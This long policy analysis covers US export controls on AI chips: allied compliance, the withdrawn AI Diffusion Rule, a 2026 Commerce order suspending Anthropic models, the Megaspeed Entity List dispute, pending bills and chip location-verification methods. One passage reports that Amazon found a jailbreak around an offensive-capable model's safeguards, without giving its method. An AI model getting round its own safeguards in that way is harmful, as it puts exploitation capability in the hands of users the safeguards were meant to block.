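Under CoCom, Washington threatened for years to stop aid to allies that sold embargoed goods, but never did. The MATCH Act is meant to make such a threat believable by taking the decision away from the president. The president would keep some control, because the Commerce Department is required to act only if diplomacy is exhausted and further delay would materially harm American security.

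### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan's government had less to agree to, because the foreign direct product rule already covered TSMC's most important work. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of organisations that Taiwanese companies need a licence to supply. Its enforcement has been weaker. TSMC made dies that reached Huawei through an intermediary while the American rule was in force, and prosecutors in Keelung did not bring their case over Nvidia servers until August 2026.

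Taiwan relies on American arms and possibly American forces, so it can hardly defy a control that Washington cares about. But Washington can't punish TSMC without losing most of its own supply of AI chips. TSMC has pledged $165 billion for plants and other facilities in Arizona, and as these are equipped, the United States will need the factories in Taiwan somewhat less. This resembles Vernon's obsolescing bargain, in which a foreign company loses bargaining power once it has invested in the host country, here the United States.

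South Korea let its companies sell HBM to China until US controls stopped them in December 2024. The controls applied to Korean memory through the foreign direct product rule, and BIS did not exempt South Korea as it exempted the Netherlands and Japan for chipmaking tools. Complying costs SK Hynix and Samsung little while memory is scarce, because they can sell every stack elsewhere. The controls also handicap the two companies' main Chinese rivals, CXMT and YMTC.

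In return, Seoul wants permission to keep its companies' older memory factories in China running, which requires American tools. BIS gave Samsung and SK Hynix open-ended permission in 2023, withdrew it in August 2025, and replaced it with a licence for 2026 alone. Like G42's approval in Abu Dhabi, the permission now ends unless Washington renews it. The MATCH Act could also hurt these factories, because its ban on immersion DUV machines applies to all buyers in China unless the final text exempts foreign owners.

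### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to set chip access terms for the whole world at once with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule gave preferential access to eighteen close allies, including all four countries above. It denied almost all access to arms-embargoed states such as China and capped the computing power that all other countries could import, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe.

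A middle-tier country could import about 50,000 H100-equivalents from 2025 to 2027, or twice that if its government signed a security agreement with Washington. Companies that passed a security review could import more. Caps make smuggling harder because a trader can't explain importing far more chips than a country's data centres could use. Megaspeed imported about 136,000 chips into Southeast Asia in three years, more than the standard caps of two countries combined.

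The caps were also low enough to hurt honest buyers. Tencent's leased cluster in Japan comes to about 34,000 H100-equivalents, two thirds of one country's cap. The European Union is planning "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 chips each. A gigafactory filled with B300s would need at least five times the ordinary cap.

The rule put Switzerland, Poland, Israel and India in the middle tier. Each already belonged to one of BIS's favourable country groups (A:5, or A:6 for Israel), so buyers there had needed no licence, and BIS demoted them without accusing them of anything. Poland is a NATO member that hosts American troops, and Nvidia develops some of its products in Israel. India, like the UAE, is a Major Defense Partner. The European Commission also protested. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the eighteen top-tier countries, so a company could have imported chips far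 more freely into Germany than into Poland, although both belong to the EU's single market.

The first compliance date was 15 May 2025. Two days before it, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The table shows what happened to buyers without a Chinese parent company:

| Buyers in | Before the rule | Under the rule | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan | No licence | Preferential access | No licence |
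| Poland, Switzerland, India, Israel | No licence | Capped | No licence |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil | No licence | Capped | Licence, unless the buyer is American-owned |
| United Arab Emirates | Licence | Capped | Licence, unless BIS has approved the end users |
| Saudi Arabia | Licence | Capped | Licence |

Poland, Switzerland, India and Israel regained their earlier access without offering anything in return. The bilateral deals that followed were mostly with governments that had needed licences all along, above all the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and those governments offered investment and security promises in exchange.

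### Why Washington dropped the rule

When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, it said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The objections of middle-tier governments were therefore at least useful as a justification. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association had also opposed the rule, and because their interests matched those of the governments, it is hard to separate industry's influence from theirs.

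But the objectors and the lobbyists had both pressed their case in January, and the Biden administration published the rule anyway. The main difference by May was the new administration. Trump's officials were imposing tariffs on many of the same countries that spring, so it is unlikely that they dropped the rule mainly to avoid offending them. The announcement also coincided with Trump's tour of the Gulf. A president who likes to sell access country by country has little reason to keep a rule that sets each country's allowance in advance.

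The change of administration probably contributed most to the rule's withdrawal, and the objections least. Lobbying probably helps explain why Washington withdrew the whole rule instead of keeping the caps and moving Poland and Switzerland into the top tier.

### The 2026 order on two AI models

In June 2026 even the favoured allies lost access to Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when the company disabled them to comply with an order the Commerce Department sent on the 12th. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail.

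Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, because Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had found what the government considered a way around those safeguards, or jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The government has not published the letter, and Tech Policy Press notes that accounts of what triggered it conflict.

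On 26 June the department let some approved organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that before the order, about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries had been using Mythos 5, many of them to look for flaws in power, water, health and telecoms systems. Some were in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Australia and South Korea. All six countries had been in the top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule, but this did not exempt them from the order.

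The leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, met in France three days after the order. President Emmanuel Macron called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction and warned that American companies would lose value if Washington could switch off access overnight. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, raised similar worries. Several delegations talked with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about a "trusted partner" status that could cover both countries and companies, but the summit ended without an agreement.

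Macron also promised more money for French AI, according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). The European Commission had already presented a "tech sovereignty" package earlier that month. Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) describes the order as a further boost to that agenda, which seems about right because the plans existed before the order.

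In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) make a stronger claim. They list two models as responses to Washington's actions: a Chinese one that the developer Z.ai released the day after the order, and a Japanese one that Sakana advertised as free of export-control risk. The order can explain the advertising, but Z.ai must have trained its model before the order. They also report that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, grew from under 2% of traffic on the service OpenRouter in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, too early for the order to have caused it, and the models' low prices could help explain it.

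Customers may still have changed their plans. The Washington think tank CEPA argues that European and Asian buyers now look for "less erratic" suppliers. A hospital or bank that has lost a tool without notice has good reason to keep a backup, even if it goes back to the first tool.

### Sovereign computing power

Many governments want the kind of sovereign computing power that G42 advertises, but in their own data centres. The European Union wants to mobilise €200 billion and build four or five gigafactories with 400,000 to 500,000 chips in all. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with Colossus 2, an American site with some 550,000 chips run by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Industrial electricity also costs roughly twice as much in Europe as in the United States. India is supporting models such as Sarvam, which are trained on Indian languages, and has a supercomputer that the UAE is paying for. Japan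 is building a limited domestic fallback while staying in global supply chains.

Sovereign AI projects mostly use American chips. In its index of these projects, CNAS found that about 70% involve a foreign partner and that four fifths of those partners are American. CNAS concludes that countries that build national data centres to avoid relying on American cloud companies mostly end up relying on another layer of American technology.

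Sovereign computing power does give an ally time to negotiate, because delivered chips keep working after a ban. A government that owns its chips and has downloaded an open-weight model can keep a hospital's software working, perhaps for several years, until the chips need replacing.

Running models domestically is also affordable. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of data centres for a government's most sensitive work at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, while a single training run for a leading model should cost more than a billion by 2027. As training methods improve, it becomes far cheaper for countries to match older models. Models at that level are good enough for much routine work, but a country defending its networks against attackers with newer models would be at a disadvantage.

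Relying on open-weight models also creates a dependence, since many of the best are Chinese. Beijing could stop its companies from releasing the next generation, and in July 2026 Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on the use of Chinese models. A government that already has a copy of the weights can keep using them, so Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping copies and the machines to run them.

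They also compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries its GPS signal, and that possibility alone led Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo. Europe could build the satellites itself, but it can't yet make a substitute for Nvidia's chips. It does make ASML's machines, which the United States can't replace. That gives the Dutch another reason to resist the MATCH Act, which would let Washington decide where ASML may sell them.

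## Politics and enforcement in Washington

The MATCH Act would take some decisions about Dutch and Japanese toolmakers away from the president. He and his officials still decide almost everything about chips, because American law lets the Commerce Department block or allow exports without asking Congress, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains. Many reversals therefore start in Washington. Without a vote in Congress, BIS gave up enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it, reversed the H20 ban after three months and suspended the Affiliates Rule after about six weeks.

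The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president's officials decide which goods to control and exempts BIS from the consultation that most agencies must hold before changing a rule. BIS can also tighten controls quickly. While the Remote Access Security Act waited in the Senate, BIS released its own rule on renting chips and put it into force three days later.

The same freedom makes policy hard to predict. On 20 November Trump said, "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries", and promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that built them. He said he had not briefed his officials, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Four months earlier his administration had cleared eight American companies to build data centres in the UAE.

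### What BIS has to work with

Congress gave BIS about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million the year before. That budget must cover every kind of controlled export, from machine tools to night-vision goggles. Company-1, the buyer in the Supermicro case, spent more than ten times that amount on servers in two years. The government's $600 million share of one quarter's licensed Hopper sales would fund BIS for two and a half years, but BIS does not get that money.

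BIS posts only about a dozen export control officers abroad, and in 2025 one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Megaspeed alone imported around 136,000 chips into that region, or 17,000 servers if each held eight. An officer who checked 100 servers a day would need 170 working days to inspect them all.

Licensing is slow too. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck at BIS, and one source called it the longest backlog in more than 30 years. The November 2026 rule adds applications for five more countries, applications from data centres that already have Chinese tenants, and monthly reports from American companies. Unless BIS hires quickly, honest buyers in Malaysia or Brazil will wait longer.

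The law allows penalties of up to twice the value of the illegal sale. In 2023 the American hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei about $1.1 billion worth of drives. BIS said this was more than twice its estimate of Seagate's profit. A company that expected such a penalty, and ignored the damage to its reputation, would still expect to profit unless it thought it had nearly a 50% chance of being caught. At the maximum penalty, a seller with a 10% profit margin would break even at a 5% chance of being caught. So BIS could deter large firms with its existing penalties if it caught violators more often.

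### The dispute over Megaspeed

Officials argued for about a year over whether to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Much of what is known comes from unnamed officials, and the Commerce Department disputes some of it.

BIS had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the investigators and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given him permission to ask about the case, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a timeline that marks which claims are only allegations. The staff declined to meet Teter, and Kessler then told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Teter has since confirmed the contact. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview*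 (2026), he recalls officials replying that it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open investigation.

On this evidence, the investigators did their job. Later in 2025, Commerce paused its work, reportedly at the Justice Department's request, and prosecutors took over.

BIS can add a company to the Entity List without a prosecution. White House and intelligence officials pressed Commerce to list Megaspeed from autumn 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*, which relays reporting by Axios. People familiar with the discussions said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick resisted because a listing could worsen trade tensions with China, and that Kessler called it "a decision for the secretary". In May 2026, before Trump travelled to Beijing, Lutnick reportedly received a memorandum on the security risks of Megaspeed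 and one of its former executives. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, had drafted it or overseen its drafting. The New York Times described the memorandum as highly classified, and the government has not released it.

The argument became public in November. On the 5th, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly asked Lutnick in the White House Situation Room why Megaspeed was not on the list. Commerce says no such conversation took place. On the 12th, the White House declared "complete confidence" in Lutnick, and the next day Bessent made his complaint on television. Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay* quotes him saying that the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative all favoured a listing, but that "Commerce…has the pen". On the 16th, Trump said of Lutnick, "He might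 have delayed it".

Commerce cannot formally block a listing alone, because a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury adds names to the Entity List by majority vote. If Bessent is right, three of those five departments were in favour, though it is unclear whether the committee ever voted. Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the result, so Lutnick's department could probably delay a listing without persuading the others.

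Prosecutors may want to delay a listing so they can collect more evidence before a suspect learns of the government's suspicions, but Megaspeed had known since BIS agents visited its site in June 2025. Waiting also left Nvidia to block sales through its "no sell" list, which does not bind anyone else. It is unclear when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The Justice and Commerce departments say it stopped in June 2025, but Teter told the House committee that he gave the order in October.

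On 12 November Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports that American officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive close to him of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Four days later BIS issued the rule on renting chips abroad, which included an unusual note that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. The two bodies thus got Commerce to issue a rule by supplying the text themselves. BIS listed Megaspeed on 23 November, less than four weeks after the first press report about the executive. Officials had failed for a year to get the company listed, and the publicity apparently brought it about.

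Nvidia's board reinstated Huang the same day. Trump and Vice President JD Vance had pressed the directors to take him back, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), though Huang denies that the president pressured the board. Trump said the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang and told Nvidia to continue its internal review of export compliance (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

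The president's position on the chips themselves was also unclear. Bessent said Trump had made it "very clear" that China should get no Nvidia chips above the A100, but eleven months earlier Trump had approved sales of the H200, which is far more powerful.

### The congressional inquiries

Lawmakers from both parties are now investigating Nvidia and the officials who regulate it. Three Republican House chairmen arranged to question Huang and Teter. Democrats on the Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees asked Lutnick for records by 1 December, to find out whether Nvidia had influenced the Megaspeed investigation. House Democrats also opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings linked to Lutnick's family had affected his decisions. Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, senior Democrats on the congressional tax committees, are examining the H200 approvals and the government's share of the revenue,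 according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Resigns After Spy Affair Reports, Lawmakers Push China Chip Curbs*.

Huang testified under oath for nearly 12 hours on 1 December. According to the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Huang acknowledged that some American AI chips had reached China, which he had previously denied, but did not specifically say they were Nvidia's. EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026) reports that the 253-page record contains "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times.

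Those answers matter legally because export law treats deliberately avoiding the facts as knowing them. They may also reflect how Nvidia organised its compliance work. Meeks said that Huang had named Teter as the person in charge of compliance and that Teter had denied it, according to *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Huang in interview, US lawmakers say* (2026). Nvidia has since set up a board committee on export controls and is recruiting a chief compliance officer, according to Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review*.

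Teter also described how the government had drafted the conditions for H200 sales. According to the House committee, Kessler sent him the proposed national security conditions in early 2026. Teter passed them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, combined their edits and, at Kessler's request, presented their position on a call between government departments. Letting buyers comment, through the seller, on conditions meant to restrain them is much harder to defend than the common practice of consulting regulated companies. The committee, whose chairman is a critic of Kessler, does not say how many of the edits BIS accepted.

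Licensing records that the chairman, Brian Mast, released in November show that BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, though none had shipped. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. In December Mast accused Kessler of helping Nvidia get around the controls, which the Commerce Department denies, according to International Business Times' *'The Spy Is Really One Of The Smallest Parts'* (2026).

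### Nvidia's argument and the security argument

Huang argues that if Chinese companies can't buy AI chips from Nvidia, they will buy them from Huawei and its Chinese competitors, which will use the money to improve their chips and then sell them around the world. If they can buy from Nvidia, he says, they will write their software for American chips and come to depend on them. In remarks he submitted to Congress on 1 December, Huang accepted that security requires some limits but opposed a ban on all sales, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). Nvidia also has a lot of money at stake, since Huang has put China's AI market at $50 billion.

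Supporters of strict controls answer that China can use the chips to train models now, while any benefit to the United States from Chinese dependence on American chips would come later, if at all. A Senate letter in November cited estimates that China's best AI is only six to nine months behind America's. With a lead that short, a large delivery of chips could matter more than Huawei's long-term sales.

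China's shortage of memory weakens, for now, Nvidia's case for keeping China dependent on American chips. China can become dependent only if Beijing allows it, and Beijing mostly refused when Washington offered the H200. Dependence also gives Washington power only if it is prepared to cut off the supply, which Nvidia lobbies against.

These arguments have changed little since 2022, but policy has shifted between them. The government followed the security argument when it imposed the original controls, widened them in October 2023 and banned H20 sales. It followed Nvidia's argument when Trump allowed H20 sales in July 2025 and H200 sales that December. Access to the president probably explains these shifts more than any new evidence does.

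Nvidia used that access against the Gain AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer AI chips to American buyers before Chinese ones. In late 2025 Nvidia and the White House got the measure removed from the annual defence bill. Eastland reports that the measure's sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, told Huang in December 2026 that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to stop it. That sum is tiny compared with the $50 billion market Nvidia hopes to sell into.

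Nvidia also reportedly gave $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom. Huang testified that the White House had asked for the money. Meeks says the gift came months before the H200 approval, but no public evidence shows that it influenced the decision.

In September 2026, Nvidia and AMD again lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the new defence bill, according to Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. This time they failed. Senators had put the main provision into their version in July, before the scandal, but the scandal seems to have helped it survive the last stage, when House and Senate leaders reconcile their versions and the White House usually gets its changes. The Gain AI Act was dropped at that stage a year earlier.

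### The bills and their chances

By 3 December congressional leaders had cleared three chip bills, including the MATCH Act, for the defence bill:

| Bill | What it would do | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access and give Congress a say over export decisions | A House committee backed it 42 to 2 in January; cleared for the defence bill |
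| Chip Security Act | Require location or inventory checks on exported AI chips and reports of suspected diversion | Cleared for the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to match American controls on chipmaking tools | Cleared for the defence bill, with softer terms on servicing |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS explicit authority over the use of chips through a network | The House passed it 369 to 22 in January; the AI Overwatch Act covers some of the same ground |

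Congress has passed a defence bill every year for at least half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump will have to sign this one because he wants the money for defence and the war with Iran. Trump vetoed a defence bill in 2020, but Congress overrode him. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety campaign group, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65%. He said this before news of the leaders' decision, so the odds are probably better now.

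The bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, according to VOA's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns*. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Their leaders support chip restrictions, so the new Congress would favour the bills. But most Senate bills need 60 votes to reach a final vote, and Trump could veto a separate chip bill much more easily than a defence budget. The bills' best chance is therefore probably this December.

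The elections will change oversight more than legislation. Democratic chairmen will be able to subpoena BIS's licensing records without Republican help. They will take charge six weeks before the deadline for data centres with Chinese tenants to get licences, and officials who approve many of those applications can expect to explain why at a public hearing.

### What a statute would fix

A statute would stop the president from trading away whatever it covers. Had the AI Overwatch Act been in force during the truce talks, Trump could not have offered China Blackwell chips, however badly the United States needed magnets, and Beijing would have had no reason to ask for the chips. A statute would also give BIS a firmer legal basis for controlling remote access than the one it claimed in November.

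By Eastland's account, the ban starts with Blackwell-class chips, so it would not by itself stop H200 sales, the biggest loosening so far. An earlier draft would have made the ban permanent, but the version the leaders cleared guarantees it for only 18 months. If Trump signed it at the end of December, the guaranteed period would end in June 2028, about five months before the earliest date he has suggested for selling Blackwells to China. In practice, the ban would mainly restrict him on newer chips.

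Congress's say over licences may also be weak. The Business Times article *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* compares the proposed system to the one for arms sales, in which Congress can vote to block a sale. The president can veto such a resolution. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. If chip licences work the same way, the new Democratic majorities would need at least 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

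Congress can't easily make a president enforce a law. In 2024 it passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app. When the ban took effect in January 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he repeatedly extended the order. A president who wanted to help Nvidia could also decline to enforce the Chip Security Act, or request a BIS budget too small to check the companies' reports.

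A statute is also hard to correct. If it set a chip threshold, Congress would have to find time to vote whenever better chips made the threshold out of date, though this would still be easier than changing CoCom's lists, which required unanimous agreement.

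## Checking where exported chips are

An export licence governs a sale, but BIS can't tell from it where the chips are a year later. Investigators usually work that out from shipping and payment records. Company-1 had been buying Supermicro servers for about two years before prosecutors charged anyone, and most smuggling may never be discovered. If a network diverted 5,000 chips a month, it would divert 120,000 if investigators took two years to uncover it, but only 10,000 if a routine check exposed it after two months.

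Regular checks also make a missing report a warning sign. At present, BIS can go on believing a buyer's story for years because most buyers never have to report on their chips again. If buyers had to account for their chips every month, a company that received 1,000 servers in March and could not produce them in April would be under suspicion by May.

The Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders have cleared for the annual defence bill, would require some kind of check on exported chips. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for controlled chips sent abroad. The department would choose among software, hardware and on-site audits.

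Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate ten methods that they think could be in place within about a year:

| Method | In use now | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | Yes | High | High |
| Fixed cameras in data centres | In similar forms | Medium | Medium, during setup only |
| Video tours directed by an auditor | In similar forms | Medium | Medium |
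| Recalling randomly chosen chips | No | High | Medium |
| Tracing chips through export documents | In similar forms | Low | Low |
| Closer checks on who owns the buyer | Yes | Medium | Low |
| Audits of those ownership checks | In similar forms | Medium | Low |
| Comparing declared use with the buyer's business | In similar forms | Low | Low |
| Audits of computing power supplied by cloud companies | No | Medium | Medium |
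| Location from signal delay | No | High | Low |

The two researchers rated the methods by their own judgement and did not test them. They recommend combining several. Signal-delay checks would run continuously on all installed chips, occasional video checks would confirm the results, and inspectors would visit only high-risk sites or places where something looked wrong.

They also want private auditors to do much of the checking because BIS is short of staff. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, nearly double its current budget. BIS would have to accredit the auditors, and no system for that exists yet. It matters who picks them, since prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that an insider arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

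### Counting chips on site

Inspectors don't have to count everything. If a share *m* of a company's chips is missing and an inspector asks to see *n* of them, chosen at random from a list of serial numbers, the chance that at least one is missing is

$$1-(1-m)^n$$

About 37% of the chips that Megaspeed imported were unaccounted for. An inspector who asked to see ten of them at random would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one missing, whereas a full count would take one officer months. Small losses are much harder to find. If 1% of the chips were missing, the inspector would need to ask for about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding a missing one. A missing chip is only a reason to ask questions, because it could be in storage or away for repair.

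This works only if BIS has the list. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's records cover what companies shipped, not what a site holds today, and that its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. They propose a central registry of chips and their owners.

They conclude from the allegedly staged Supermicro inspection that inspectors should confirm that the machines run, examine the labels, and check the identities of the staff who meet them. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, fairly criticizes the bill for calling for "periodic" audits when they should be random or at very short notice. The Commerce Department could still fix this in its own rules.

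BIS could recall a few chips for inspection instead of travelling to them. The owner of a chosen chip would have 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby American embassy or consulate, which would check it and send it back. The disruption should be small, since one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that operators already replace about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. Embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

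Cameras are cheaper than visits, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses sealed ones to watch nuclear material. But the IAEA's early inspections in Iraq concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret weapons programme. Cameras in declared data centres likewise can't detect undeclared data centres, although a registry would at least show how many chips were missing from the declared sites.

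### Exporters' and operators' records

Auditors can trace a sample of chips through contracts, shipping documents and warehouse logs. This is cheap, but it relies on records that the suspect may have written. Checking a buyer's ownership in company registries and commercial databases is better at preventing a bad sale, but it doesn't show where the chips go afterwards.

Cloud companies' records have become more useful since November. When Avellar and Grunewald wrote their paper, BIS did not regulate rented computing power, and they presented audits of it as a future measure. Now an operator needs a licence to supply a Chinese company with more than 12 million TPP, and its allocation logs and bills are the obvious evidence. The audits Avellar and Grunewald describe add up the operations a customer runs over six months. The BIS limit applies to capacity, so an auditor would also need to know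 how many chips the customer had at any one time. Because each operator sees only its own customers, they propose that operators share warning signs through a system like the one banks use against fraud.

Software can also help identify what a tenant is doing. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, though only where operators cooperated. These are of limited help with the exception for recommender systems, because companies train those too and the classifiers don't distinguish one kind of AI model from another.

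### Location from signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that a chip is close. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips each hold a unique cryptographic key. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the server times the reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

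$$d = \frac{200 \times t}{2} = 100t \text{ km}$$

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China. A server in Hanoi would need a reply in under 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China, because the border is only about 150 km away. Replies to several servers narrow the area further.

A slow reply may come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested network. The method also works only for chips that are installed and connected, so it can't track a server in storage. A registry with a deadline for each chip's first reply would partly solve this, because BIS would know which delivered chips had never come online.

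Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that a determined operator could mislead a system that checks chip locations, and they suggest placing more servers near high-risk countries and registering each chip to a site. Their "high" rating for effectiveness therefore seems generous until someone tests the method against a serious opponent. Engineers have built only a basic prototype for the H100.

Checking where chips are is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that it would cost under $1 million for the chips' built-in software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Ansari estimates less than $1 million in total over several years, though both papers rely on the same earlier study. Even $12.5 million is only about half a percent of what Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper sales to China in a single quarter.

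### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced software that can estimate where its chips are. Nvidia described it as an optional service that customers install themselves to monitor their chips' temperature, power use and errors. The program on the customer's machines can read data but can't change how a chip works. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, the software estimates location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as precisely as other internet services do, and would be available first for Blackwell chips.

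An optional tool does little against smuggling, because the operators worth checking are the least likely to install it. Rajaraman and colleagues make a related point about any monitoring program that the operator controls.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for some foreign companies that rent out AI chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool's results will support Commerce Department audits and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia could stop selling to a customer that refused, but it would lose revenue,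 which is a good reason for BIS to audit the results itself.

The announcement also weakened the industry's claim that such checks might not work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", though he has nothing in writing.

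### Cellular networks and limits built into chips

Delays on ordinary networks vary a lot, and a verifier has to accept the slowest honest reply. Each millisecond between the fastest and slowest honest replies adds about 100 km of uncertainty. Rajaraman and colleagues propose putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package and a private 5G cell at every approved site. In their simulations, honest replies over ordinary 5G varied by 39 milliseconds, which adds about 3,900 km of uncertainty. A low-delay version of 5G cut the variation to 2.6 milliseconds and the uncertainty to about 260 km.

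The proposed chip would also receive a short lease to run after each successful check and stop computing when the lease expired. An earlier design permanently disabled a chip after one failed check, even if its owner was honest. If one in 1,000 replies from an honest owner's chip arrives too late, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 checks is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. In the simulations, the earlier design would have permanently disabled 11 of 20 chips with honest owners. With leases, none stopped for longer than one check.

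The researchers simulated one chip per cell with no other traffic, while a real site would have thousands of chips. The scheme also needs new chips, so it cannot cover those already abroad.

Other proposals would build the limit into the processor's circuits. One design that Ansari reviews would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each of which would stop working unless it received a fresh cryptographic licence. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Another design would cut a chip to 1% of its normal speed when its licence ran out. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had the feature. Work that began now would therefore become useful between about 2032 and 2034.

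### G42's assurance scheme

In late February 2026, G42 announced plans for a "common operating picture" that would continuously record the location, physical control and authorised use of each of its American chips, and show this to American officials. G42 also plans to use cryptography to track what its clusters compute, down to individual tokens (the words or parts of words that a model processes). If that works, it could help show that no unapproved company is renting the chips, which a location check can't do.

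The chips run inside what G42 calls its Regulated Technology Environment, which screens staff, restricts access and logs activity. G42 developed it with the American and Emirati governments. G42 says in *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, carried by AAP, that its chip licences build on the shared monitoring and that the environment is approved under BIS guidelines.

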